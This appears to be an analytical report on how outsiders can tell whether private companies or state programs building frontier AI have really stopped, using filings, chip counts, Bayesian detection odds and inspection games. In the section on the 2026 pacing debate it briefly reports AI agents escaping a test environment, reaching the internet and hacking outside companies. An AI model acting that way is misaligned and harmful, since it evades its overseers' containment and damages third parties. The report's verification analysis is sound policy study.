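# Observability of private frontier AI efforts compared with state-run AI programs

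## What counts as stopping, and who is watching

Observability is how likely a given observer is to notice a given activity within a given time. Here, the activity is building the most capable AI models. Companies currently do most of this work, under commercial and securities law, but a government can also do it or commission it under secrecy law. Private and state-run efforts leave different traces, meaning anything an outsider can detect, such as a filing, a building, a purchase, a job notice or a leak. The differences matter most when a developer says it has stopped, because its rivals must then decide whether to stop as well.

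Suppose a company listed on a US stock exchange and a program run by a foreign defense ministry on a military base both announce a halt, and a rival government has to decide whether to believe them. The government can check the company's next quarterly report to see whether spending on equipment has fallen. Hundreds of the company's employees also know what they are working on, and some of them will talk to reporters or take jobs elsewhere. For the military program, the government has only the announcement, some satellite pictures of the base and whatever its spies can collect. The program's budget may be secret, its staff face prison for talking, and it never had customers who would notice a missing product.

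A company's claim that it has stopped is still not reliable on its own. Its financial accounts will not show what its chips are computing, and the "halt" in its press release may cover only one part of the work.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier AI effort is a project that trains, or does research towards, models at or near the highest current capability. It needs compute, the processing capacity or number of operations used to train or run AI models. A developer buys or rents tens of thousands of specialized chips and houses them in data centers, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. This step leaves the most solid evidence: land deals, building permits, grid connections, orders to suppliers, and buildings visible in satellite images.

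Researchers then look for better ways to use the chips. They test changes to a model's design, data or training method in many small experiments, and keep the changes that help. A single experiment leaves almost no evidence outside the building. Outsiders mostly see the people who do this work, through job notices, published papers and staff who change employers.

The large training run applies the best recipe at full scale. In the first phase, pretraining, thousands of chips work in step for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text and other data well. In later training, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. From outside, a run shows up mainly as electricity use and heat. A data center answering customers' questions (inference) also draws power and gives off heat, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

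Developers usually use a finished model internally first. This use of an unreleased model is called internal deployment, and staff have the model write code, run experiments and check results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that internal deployment has become the main driver of progress. He dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Internal deployment is probably the hardest step to observe because it requires no product, announcement or new building.

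Release comes last, if it comes at all. The company sells access to the model or publishes its weights (the model's internal numbers), and anyone can then test what it can do. A military program can skip this stage because, unlike a company, it doesn't need releases to earn money.

### Four kinds of stop

A developer can halt any one of four activities and carry on with the rest.

| What stops | What can continue | What an outsider might notice |
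|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Experiments, internal use of existing models, sales, building | No stronger model appears, months later |
| Capabilities research (the search for methods that make models more able) | Large runs with known methods, sales, building | Fewer papers and job notices, staff moving to other work |
| Internal use of models for research | Research by people, training, sales, building | Almost nothing, without access to the developer's systems |
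| Construction | All work on chips already installed | Idle building sites, cancelled orders |

A promise to stop large training runs means little until it states a size. The number of operations in a run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, times the duration. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-managed run might achieve 40% of that. In 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) 100,000 such chips perform

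10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations that takes one month on 100,000 chips would take ten months on 10,000. A limit of 10^26 operations per run covers both runs, but a promise not to use 100,000 chips at once allows the slower one. The slower run is also easier to overlook because it needs a tenth of the power.

Capabilities research is harder to define. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can be described as either safety work or product improvement, and a developer that has promised to stop capabilities research but continue safety work will decide for itself which experiments are allowed.

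A halt to training may achieve little if research and construction continue. If a company halts its large runs for six months, its researchers can keep testing new methods with help from its best existing model while builders finish another data center. When training resumes, the company has better training methods and more chips, so its next model may not be much weaker than it would have been without the halt, even though the company kept its word. A rival that sees construction continuing might also wrongly conclude that the company lied, although the promise never covered construction.

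Developers' own statements in 2026 show that what counts as stopping depends heavily on the wording. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that Anthropic later combined a delay to one pretraining run with a short wait before a new model is allowed to help improve the next. Those are partial stops to two different activities.

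### Three observers

How observable an effort is depends on who is looking. Three kinds of observer matter most.

Public analysts are journalists, academics and research groups. They work from what anyone can obtain: company accounts, court records, permits, job notices, commercial satellite images, and released models, which they can test themselves. They can also interview insiders, but can't compel anyone to answer. An employee of a private company who talks risks dismissal or a lawsuit, while an employee of a classified program risks prison, so interviews reveal much less about state work. Analysts' great strength is that they publish their findings, so other people can check and correct them.

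A competing company has all of this, and it also buys from the same few chip suppliers as its rival, seeks the same customers and interviews the same engineers. Job candidates carry news in both directions. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. A company also has records of how others use its models, which bear on distillation, the extraction of one model's abilities by training another on its answers. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless.

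AI companies cannot legally steal each other's files, and competition law makes it risky for them to exchange plans, even for a good purpose. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company has hardly any advantage over a public analyst in observing a military program, which sells nothing and recruits in secret.

A foreign intelligence service can use national technical means, which are a state's own collection methods, such as satellites and signals interception, and need no consent from the state observed. It can also recruit agents and break into networks, which its own law may authorize even though the target's law punishes it. No other observer has much chance of seeing inside a military program. But the service has to divide its attention among many targets, and it seldom shows its evidence, so allies and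 the public have to take its conclusions on trust. Domestic law also tends to restrict spying at home. A service may therefore know more about a foreign laboratory than about a company in its own capital, and its government has to learn about the company by regulating it or asking it for information.

### Observability, transparency and verification

None of these observers needs the developer's help. Transparency, by contrast, is what the developer chooses to show. A company can publish a long safety report on a model it sells and nothing about a stronger one deployed internally. A ministry can invite the press to one of its five laboratories. Both are being transparent, but the stronger model and the other four laboratories remain almost as hard to observe as before.

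Verification means checking a declared commitment with methods that the checked party has agreed to or cannot prevent. It needs a commitment precise enough to check. The engineering firm amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives three examples of claims that a developer might one day be able to prove to outsiders:

- certain chips are doing only inference and no training;
- the model at work on certain chips, for instance in internal research, is a specific one that has passed agreed tests;
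- training follows agreed code and data.

The first claim would support a stop to training runs, and the second would support a limit on internal use. The third would constrain a run without stopping it. None of them applies to construction, which satellites already monitor fairly well, or to research done with whiteboards and small experiments, which is hard to monitor by any method. The firm says its list is not final. It also builds such tools, so it stands to gain from demand for them.

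Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists with employee-like access who confirm that a company keeps its safety commitments. He calls this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with such people. This counts as verification because the company has agreed to the method, but a foreign government would still be relying on evaluators whom the company let in. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes another form of verification, in which on-site inspectors could question staff and examine hardware by hand.

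A declared commitment also distinguishes a covert project from an ordinary secret one. A covert project continues in secret after its owner has said or agreed that it would stop. A military laboratory that never made such a commitment may be entirely secret without being covert in this sense, and finding it would not reveal a broken commitment.

### From private to state-run

How private or state-run an AI effort is depends on who funds it, who owns the equipment and the results, who directs the work, and who can classify it. At one extreme, a company is funded by investors and customers, chooses its own projects, and keeps only trade secrets. At the other, a government laboratory has a military chain of command, secrecy laws covering everything it does, and perhaps a black budget, meaning government spending whose purpose, and sometimes amount, is classified.

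Real efforts fall between fully private and fully state-run, and their position can change. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. All three companies are privately owned, but the dispute was over how far the state could direct the use of their work. The Chinese state is involved in a different way, through what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a system of mandatory registration and testing of models. Registration lets Beijing observe companies without owning them, but foreign observers learn from it only what Beijing chooses to publish.

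Classification is probably the most important of the four questions for observability. A university group funded entirely by public grants may publish everything it finds, while a private contractor on a classified contract may not even confirm that the contract exists. So ownership, the easiest of the four to look up, can be a poor guide to how much an outsider will see.

### The 2026 debate on pacing

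All this was fairly theoretical until July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 names and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical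 and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the world lacks these tools and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in three steps: embedded evaluators in each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly agreed.

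Washington ruled out a halt to AI development. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments also ruled out a halt. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves" while pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

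Beijing had its own reasons to refuse. Amodei had paired his call for cooperation with a call to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and the state-run *Global Times* described the essay as a Cold War playbook. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In comments to ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the US wants it while restricting China's access to compute. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which does not commit either of them to slowing development.

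In November Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not get there first. He asked for legal speed limits instead. A speed limit is harder for an outside observer to confirm than a halt, because chips run and staff come to work whether or not the developer is complying. The observer has to judge how fast the work is going.

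## How much the absence of evidence proves

Suppose a rival announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and a year later nobody has seen any sign of one. That is some evidence that the runs stopped. The more likely it is that someone would have noticed continued runs, the stronger the evidence.

The detection probability, d, is the chance that an observer would notice a continuing effort within one year. The false alarm rate, f, is the chance that an effort that has stopped still produces signs that look like continued work in that year. For instance, a data center that has switched from training to inference can look much the same from outside.

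A continuing effort stays silent with probability 1 − d, and a stopped one with probability 1 − f. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, combines these with the observer's earlier opinion:

odds of a stop after silence = odds of a stop before × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

The odds of a stop are the probability that the rival has stopped divided by the probability that it hasn't. Even odds mean a 50% probability of a stop, and odds of 10 to 1 mean about 91%.

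### Silence and alarms in numbers

The numbers here are illustrative. With even starting odds, f = 0 and d = 0.9, silence multiplies the odds of a stop by 1/0.1 = 10, which raises confidence in a stop to about 91%. If d is 0.3, the multiplier is only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and confidence reaches 59%. A quiet year at a company with talkative staff and public accounts could therefore be strong evidence of a stop, while one at a military base is weak evidence. Raising f to 0.2 and keeping d at 0.9 lowers the multiplier to 0.8/0.1 = 8 and confidence to about 89%.

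After an alarm, the observer instead multiplies the odds of a stop by f/d. If f = 0.2 and d = 0.9, an alarm lowers confidence in a stop from 50% to about 18%. If f = 0, it lowers confidence to zero.

| d | f | Confidence in a stop after silence, starting from 50% | After silence, starting from 20% | After an alarm, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 91% | 71% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 89% | 67% | 18% |
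| 0.3 | 0 | 59% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 53% | 22% | 40% |

The rate of false alarms barely changes how much the absence of an alarm proves, but it largely determines how much an alarm proves. In the bottom row, the observer learns little whether or not there is an alarm.

The starting odds matter as much as the monitoring. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that two analysts who start with different views of the other side can both reason correctly from the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. He also objects to describing a monitoring system by its detection probability, d, alone. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, explained that American intelligence called its monitoring "high confidence" if it had a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation. A monitor that always declares a violation would meet that standard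 with a d of 1, but its false alarm probability, f, would also be 1, so its alarms would carry no information.

Even a tiny false alarm rate f can make most alarms false when there are many places to check. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a system for finding a nuclear warhead hidden in a large constellation of satellites, with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand per satellite. The design allows for about ten false alarms. If there is one warhead, each alarm has only about an 8% chance of being the right one, so the inspectors take a second, closer look at every satellite that sets off an alarm. A government watching thousands of data centers would need a similar second step before it accused anyone.

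### Why a start is easier to show than a stop

Authentic logs of a training run dated after the announced halt would be enough to prove that work is continuing, because a developer that had stopped could not have produced them. No single piece of evidence can prove that work has stopped everywhere. A picture of a dark, cold data center shows only that that data center is idle, and the rival may have another. In the formula, silence multiplies the odds that work has stopped by at most 1/(1 − d), so certainty would require d to be exactly 1 across every site the rival might use.

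Analysts can estimate the most that the rival could be hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does this by counting chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, analysts can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and probably much of the rest, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The paper concludes that hiding a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100) would be difficult, but that nobody can rule one out with full confidence.

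A ceiling of a million hidden chips is loose, because that many chips, if they were as fast as H100s and all in one place, could finish the 10^26-operation run worked out earlier in about three days. Gathering them would be conspicuous, though. A ceiling on hidden chips also doesn't show that a developer has stopped capabilities research or internal use of its models, since both can continue on known chips. Each kind of stop needs its own d, and for internal use d may be close to zero.

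Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that some doubt will always remain and argues that governments decide politically how much to tolerate. In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists.

### Finding out in time

An observer also needs to know when detection is likely to come. The simplest model gives a continuing effort the same chance of discovery in every month, at a constant detection rate h. In a short interval Δt the effort escapes notice with probability 1 − hΔt. Multiplying over many such intervals gives the chance that it stays unseen for a time t:

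P(unseen for time t) = exp(−ht), so d = 1 − exp(−ht).

If f is zero, t months of silence multiply the odds that the effort has stopped by exp(ht), where h is the monthly rate at which a continuing effort would be detected. Each further quiet month multiplies the odds by the same factor. A d of 0.9 over a year corresponds to an h of about 0.19 a month, and a d of 0.3 to about 0.03.

Suppose that a covert project needs six months to gain an important advantage. The well-observed project has a 32% chance of staying unseen that long, and the poorly observed one 84%. If the other side also needs three months to respond, it has to find the project by the end of the third month. Its chance of doing so is 44% for the well-observed project and 9% for the poorly observed one, so even with an annual d of 0.9 it is more likely to miss that deadline than to meet it. Daley makes the same point about an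 agreement under which a forbidden run is detected only after the developer has trained and copied the model, when it is too late for the finding to serve as a warning.

Even poor monitoring is likely to detect a slow project. With an annual detection probability d of 0.3, a project has only about a 3% chance of staying unseen for ten years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on a similarly long delay in its scenario for a US–China agreement. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

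I would not put much weight on the decade.

The group reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, and its members consider them much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI has already started to speed up AI research. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents) without giving the US unambiguous evidence.

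A constant h is also a simplification. Buying chips and putting up buildings attract much more attention than running the finished site. If h is high in the first year and then drops to almost zero, five quiet years are hardly better evidence than one. False alarms also build up over time, so d and f have to cover the same period. A rival that stopped last year can also start again next month.

### Where the sum misleads

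The formula is only as good as the d that goes into it, and observers have several reasons to set d too high.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence when sources can fail together. Suppose three sources each have a 70% chance of noticing a covert project. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time, and finding nothing multiplies the odds that the rival has stopped by 37. If they always fail together, the multiplier is 3.3, the same as for a single source. Most real cases fall somewhere between. If there is a 20% chance that the rival has found a way around every source, the multiplier can't exceed 5, however many sources the observer adds.

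*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses. But satellite pictures, electricity records and suppliers' documents are all best at revealing large data centers. The report notes that training spread over many smaller clusters is increasingly successful, and a project that trained this way could make all three sources less useful. Layers help most when they depend on different mistakes by the rival, such as putting up a building too large to hide and hiring an employee willing to talk.

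The rival can also shape what the observer sees. It can leave a known site idle for satellites to see and move the work elsewhere. If the site would look idle whether or not the rival had stopped, seeing it idle should not change the observer's estimate of the odds that the rival has stopped.

Sometimes the rival can lower d without faking anything. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines the use of particle detectors to check that a country has not diverted material from a naval reactor. Inspectors must keep false alarms below 5%, so the host country can choose an arrangement that forces them to set the alarm threshold as high as possible, which lets more real diversions through. The study therefore calculates the detection probability that inspectors can secure whatever the host does. That worst-case d is safer to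 use against a rival that plans its concealment.

Planted signs of activity instead raise f, and after enough false leads an observer may start to ignore real ones. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence collection cheap but flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will matter more.

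Interference can backfire, though. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) model a weak country that may be building a nuclear bomb and a strong one that may attack to prevent it. The weak country can open its facilities to inspection or use technology to disrupt the strong country's intelligence. In the model, better disruption leaves the weak country worse off and makes it more likely to allow inspections. Presumably this is because the strong country knows its intelligence may be corrupted and no longer fully trusts a report that there is no bomb.

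The last problem is that analysts estimate d from a list of known secret programs, which omits any that nobody found. If observers found four programs and missed one, d was 0.8. If they missed four, d was 0.5, and the multiplier for silence falls from 5 to 2. Estimates of h are also less reliable, because the slowest discoveries have not happened yet.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had "zero known major failures", but that count would miss any failure that went undetected. Allison and Herzog (2025) face the same problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, where they assume 0.05 secret attempts to build a bomb per year. They check this figure against four programs uncovered between 1991 and 2024. Leaving out two that began before 1991 gives about 0.06 a year, close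 to their assumption. But if monitors found only half of all attempts, the true rate would be twice that.

Analysts can try to correct for the missing cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations and finds evidence that smugglers had taken nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate of the real total is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases would be a little under half of the total at the median estimate and less than a fifth at the top of the range.

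### When the rival knows it is being watched

So far the starting odds have not depended on d. In practice, a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Inspection games model this interaction mathematically. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines them as games between an inspector and a party that may want to break a legal obligation and chooses strategically whether to do so. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that makes compliance the better choice for that party.

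Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn began the study of inspection games in the early 1960s with US–Soviet arms control in mind. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with set probabilities. If the inspector always checks, the other side never cheats and the checks are wasted, but if the inspector then stops checking, the other side has reason to cheat again. Later models added complications that matter for AI. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) deals with an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes work by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus that includes both false alarms and missed violations and sets a fixed goal for how soon violations must be detected.

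Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that the better the verification technology is, the less often the inspector will use it. O'Neill shows that a better system can also leave its user less sure what an alarm means. In his example, a weak monitor detects 30% of violations and has a 20% false alarm rate, while a better one detects 76% and has a 10% false alarm rate. Under the weak monitor, the other side cheats 53% of the time, and an alarm means a 63% chance of a violation. Under the better one, it cheats 12% of the time, and an alarm means a 50% chance. But the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence of compliance under the better monitor, where it means a 97% chance that the other side has complied, compared with 50% under the weak one.

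The table above may understate how much the absence of evidence proves about a well-observed rival, because it holds the starting odds of a covert project fixed. Good monitoring can lower those odds by deterring the rival, but only if the rival knows how good the monitoring is, so a secret intelligence source can detect a covert project without having any deterrent effect.

How much the absence of evidence proves also depends on the type of rival. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) distinguishes a violator who will cheat regardless of monitoring, a complier who never will, and a "deterrable" party who cheats only if monitoring is weak. If the deterrable type is likely enough, the inspector should set the alarm threshold to influence the other side's choice. Otherwise, the inspector does better to treat the other side's behavior as given and weigh the evidence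 by Bayes' rule. A government convinced that its rival would never give up the race should expect little from deterrence and assign a low prior probability that the rival has stopped.

Allison and Herzog also account for technological change. They give would-be bomb-makers a score for concealment and monitors a score for detection, and the gap between the scores sets the chance that monitors catch an attempt. That chance never falls below 10%. The monitors start 30 points ahead, which makes detection practically certain in the model. The chance drops to 90% only once their lead has shrunk to about five points. Allison and Herzog chose these settings for plausibility and offer the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast.

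If concealment technology doubles every three years, the model yields 0.17 undetected attempts per decade, or a 16% chance of at least one. If it doubles every seven months, the figure rises to 0.40 attempts. A large program of better detectors removes nearly all the risk in the slow case, but in the fast case it only lowers the figure from 0.40 to 0.39. An estimate of d from past decades can therefore go out of date quickly. Allison and Herzog find that when concealment is improving fast, introducing a better detector two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as good.

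## Company accounts, contracts and required reports

Company accounts are among the few sources of information on a private AI effort that appear on a fixed schedule and carry a legal penalty for lying. They show fairly well how much a developer spends on compute, but they are less useful for telling how that compute is used, because a developer usually pays for rented chips whether they are training a model, serving customers or sitting idle.

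### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not vouched for the prospectus's accuracy, so readers depend on the auditors and on the legal penalties for false statements. Investors who lose money can sue over a material false statement in a prospectus even if the company made it honestly, and deliberate lying can bring up to five years in prison.

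EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, so spending roughly tripled in half a year. Even a plateau would be noticeable after such rapid growth, though a chip shortage could also cause one.

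Compute spending is a much better guide than profit or loss for an observer looking for a halt. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, partly because of a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

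Anthropic also divided that line by purpose, which is unusual. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), most of the first-half compute bill went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Probably at least about $6 billion, then, was not spent on serving customers.

A narrower halt would be much harder to see. US accounting rules classify the search for new methods, large training runs and improvements to existing products as research and development. A developer that stopped its large runs and used the chips for small experiments would report the same total. The split between research and serving customers is also partly a matter of judgment, because the same chips can do both. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to move work between different chips and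 cloud providers. And in later training, when a model attempts tasks for reward, much of the computing consists of generating answers, just as it does for customers, except that the company uses the answers to train the model.

Outsiders can also misread the spending categories in company accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of the year. That is more than its total compute spending for the period, so the figure presumably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

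A company could hide some of its research by booking the spending as a cost of serving customers. This would make its product look less profitable, which no company seeking investors wants, but it would be more tempted to do this if a government were using reported research spending to check compliance with a halt.

The accounts contain no separate figure for internal deployment. The only thing close to one is a warning Anthropic added to its list of risks in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Rijo. The warning fits what Amodei wrote in September about AI speeding up its own development. But lawyers write risk factors to protect the company from lawsuits, so they tend to mention whatever might happen. If Anthropic later removed the warning, an outsider could not tell whether it had stopped using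 its models for research or had revised its forecast.

### How late the figures arrive

The financial statements in the October prospectus stopped at June 30, and some readers suspected that Anthropic was hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unlikely because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and he expected the results in the next amendment. Anthropic published unaudited third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

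Companies update their accounts this often only while they are preparing to sell shares. Once listed, a US company reports within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of its first three quarters, and within 60 to 90 days of its financial year-end, depending on its size and how long it has been listed. If a company halted training on January 1, the first accounts to cover the halt would appear in mid-May. If it halted training partway through a quarter, that quarter's accounts would combine the halt with the weeks of normal work before it. President Trump has urged a switch to half-yearly reports, which would add months to the delay.

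A short halt in training would have little effect on a company's accounts. In November, for example, Anthropic announced a delay to one pretraining run. Research and other training can use the same chips while that run is delayed, so I doubt anyone could detect the delay in the figures for that quarter, which may not appear until the end of March 2027.

A listed company must report the end of a major contract within four business days if the contract was outside its ordinary business or if its business substantially depended on it. A large compute contract could qualify, and cancelling one would be a better sign of a real halt than anything in the quarterly accounts.

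### Why the bills continue after a halt

Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion by early November 2026, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

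About $213.8 billion of the total comes from arrangements that Anthropic or its supplier can end, or that begin only if certain conditions are met. The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, would mostly remain payable after a halt. An observer who took these payments as proof of continued training would be raising a false alarm, and could do so for years.

The formula for silence can quantify this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer that keeps training has a 98% chance of keeping its compute spending high over the next year, and one that has stopped has a 90% chance because of its contracts. Continued high spending is then almost no evidence of cheating, since an observer who began at even odds should lower confidence in a stop only from 50% to 48%. A sharp fall in spending is decent evidence of a stop, because it raises the odds of one fivefold and the observer's confidence to 83%.

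Contracts that a developer can leave quickly are more informative. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, under short-term commitments that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company that had stopped training would want to drop this expensive capacity first, but so would a company that was expanding. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity in data centers dedicated to it. A fall in short-term spending is therefore evidence that training has stopped only if long-term spending doesn't rise to replace it.

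The dates when contracts were signed also help show whether a developer is observing a halt. Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud grew from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus to $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later. Payments under a contract signed before a halt are expected, but a large new contract signed afterwards needs an explanation. The developer may have a good one, since serving more customers also takes more chips. If the developer had promised to stop construction, however, new commitments to unbuilt data centers would be direct evidence of a breach.

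A lasting halt should eventually show up in a company's accounts. If a company permanently stops using capacity that it must still pay for, US accounting rules generally require it to record a loss early instead of spreading the cost over the remaining years. Auditors would ask about tens of billions of dollars' worth of idle chips. A six-month pause would probably not trigger the rule, and a company that rented out the chips or used them to serve customers might have little or no loss to record.

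### What suppliers and lenders report

Even if an AI developer doesn't have to publish accounts, the other party to a large compute contract may have to. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed a prospectus in May 2026, when Anthropic was still private. According to The Star's *Anthropic nears first quarterly profit, agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion monthly* (2026), the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centers. Either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic said it had stopped training but kept such a contract, the payments would be better evidence of continued work than payments under a take-or-pay lease, which it would owe whether or not it used the capacity.

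Listed cloud providers report their backlog every quarter. The backlog, formally called remaining performance obligations, is contracted revenue for services the provider has not yet delivered. It can reveal a private developer's plans. For example, Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion at the end of 2025 and said that about 45% of it came from OpenAI. But the accounting rules exclude most of the value of contracts that customers can cancel cheaply, so the backlog consists largely of contracts that would stay in place after a halt. It would then shrink only slowly, as the provider delivered the capacity. The backlog also doesn't distinguish capacity used for training from capacity used to serve customers.

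Cloud providers know more than they publish. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its suppliers, investors and competitors, might gain insight into its compute requirements. A supplier would probably notice within days if a customer's use of a large cluster changed suddenly. The supplier's contracts may forbid it to tell anyone, but a government could order it to report.

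Chip suppliers must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, but they don't have to name it. Nvidia reported that two customers, which it called Customer A and Customer B, supplied 23% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025. These were direct customers, a group that includes companies that build servers and resell them, so one of them could be buying for several developers. If one developer stopped buying, that might not be visible in the server maker's total.

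Loans for data centers also produce documents. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, financed largely by about $27 billion of privately placed debt. The venture owns the site and Meta rents it, so most of the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Lenders want to know whether the tenant will pay the rent, but they have little reason to ask whether it's training a model, because the rent will service the debt either way. New borrowing is again more informative than old borrowing, especially for checking whether a company is keeping a promise to stop construction.

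| Document | Who must publish it | When | Legal risk of lying | Can it separate training from serving customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | A company selling shares to the public | Before the sale, with amendments | Lawsuits by investors; prison for deliberate lies | Partly, if the company divides its compute costs |
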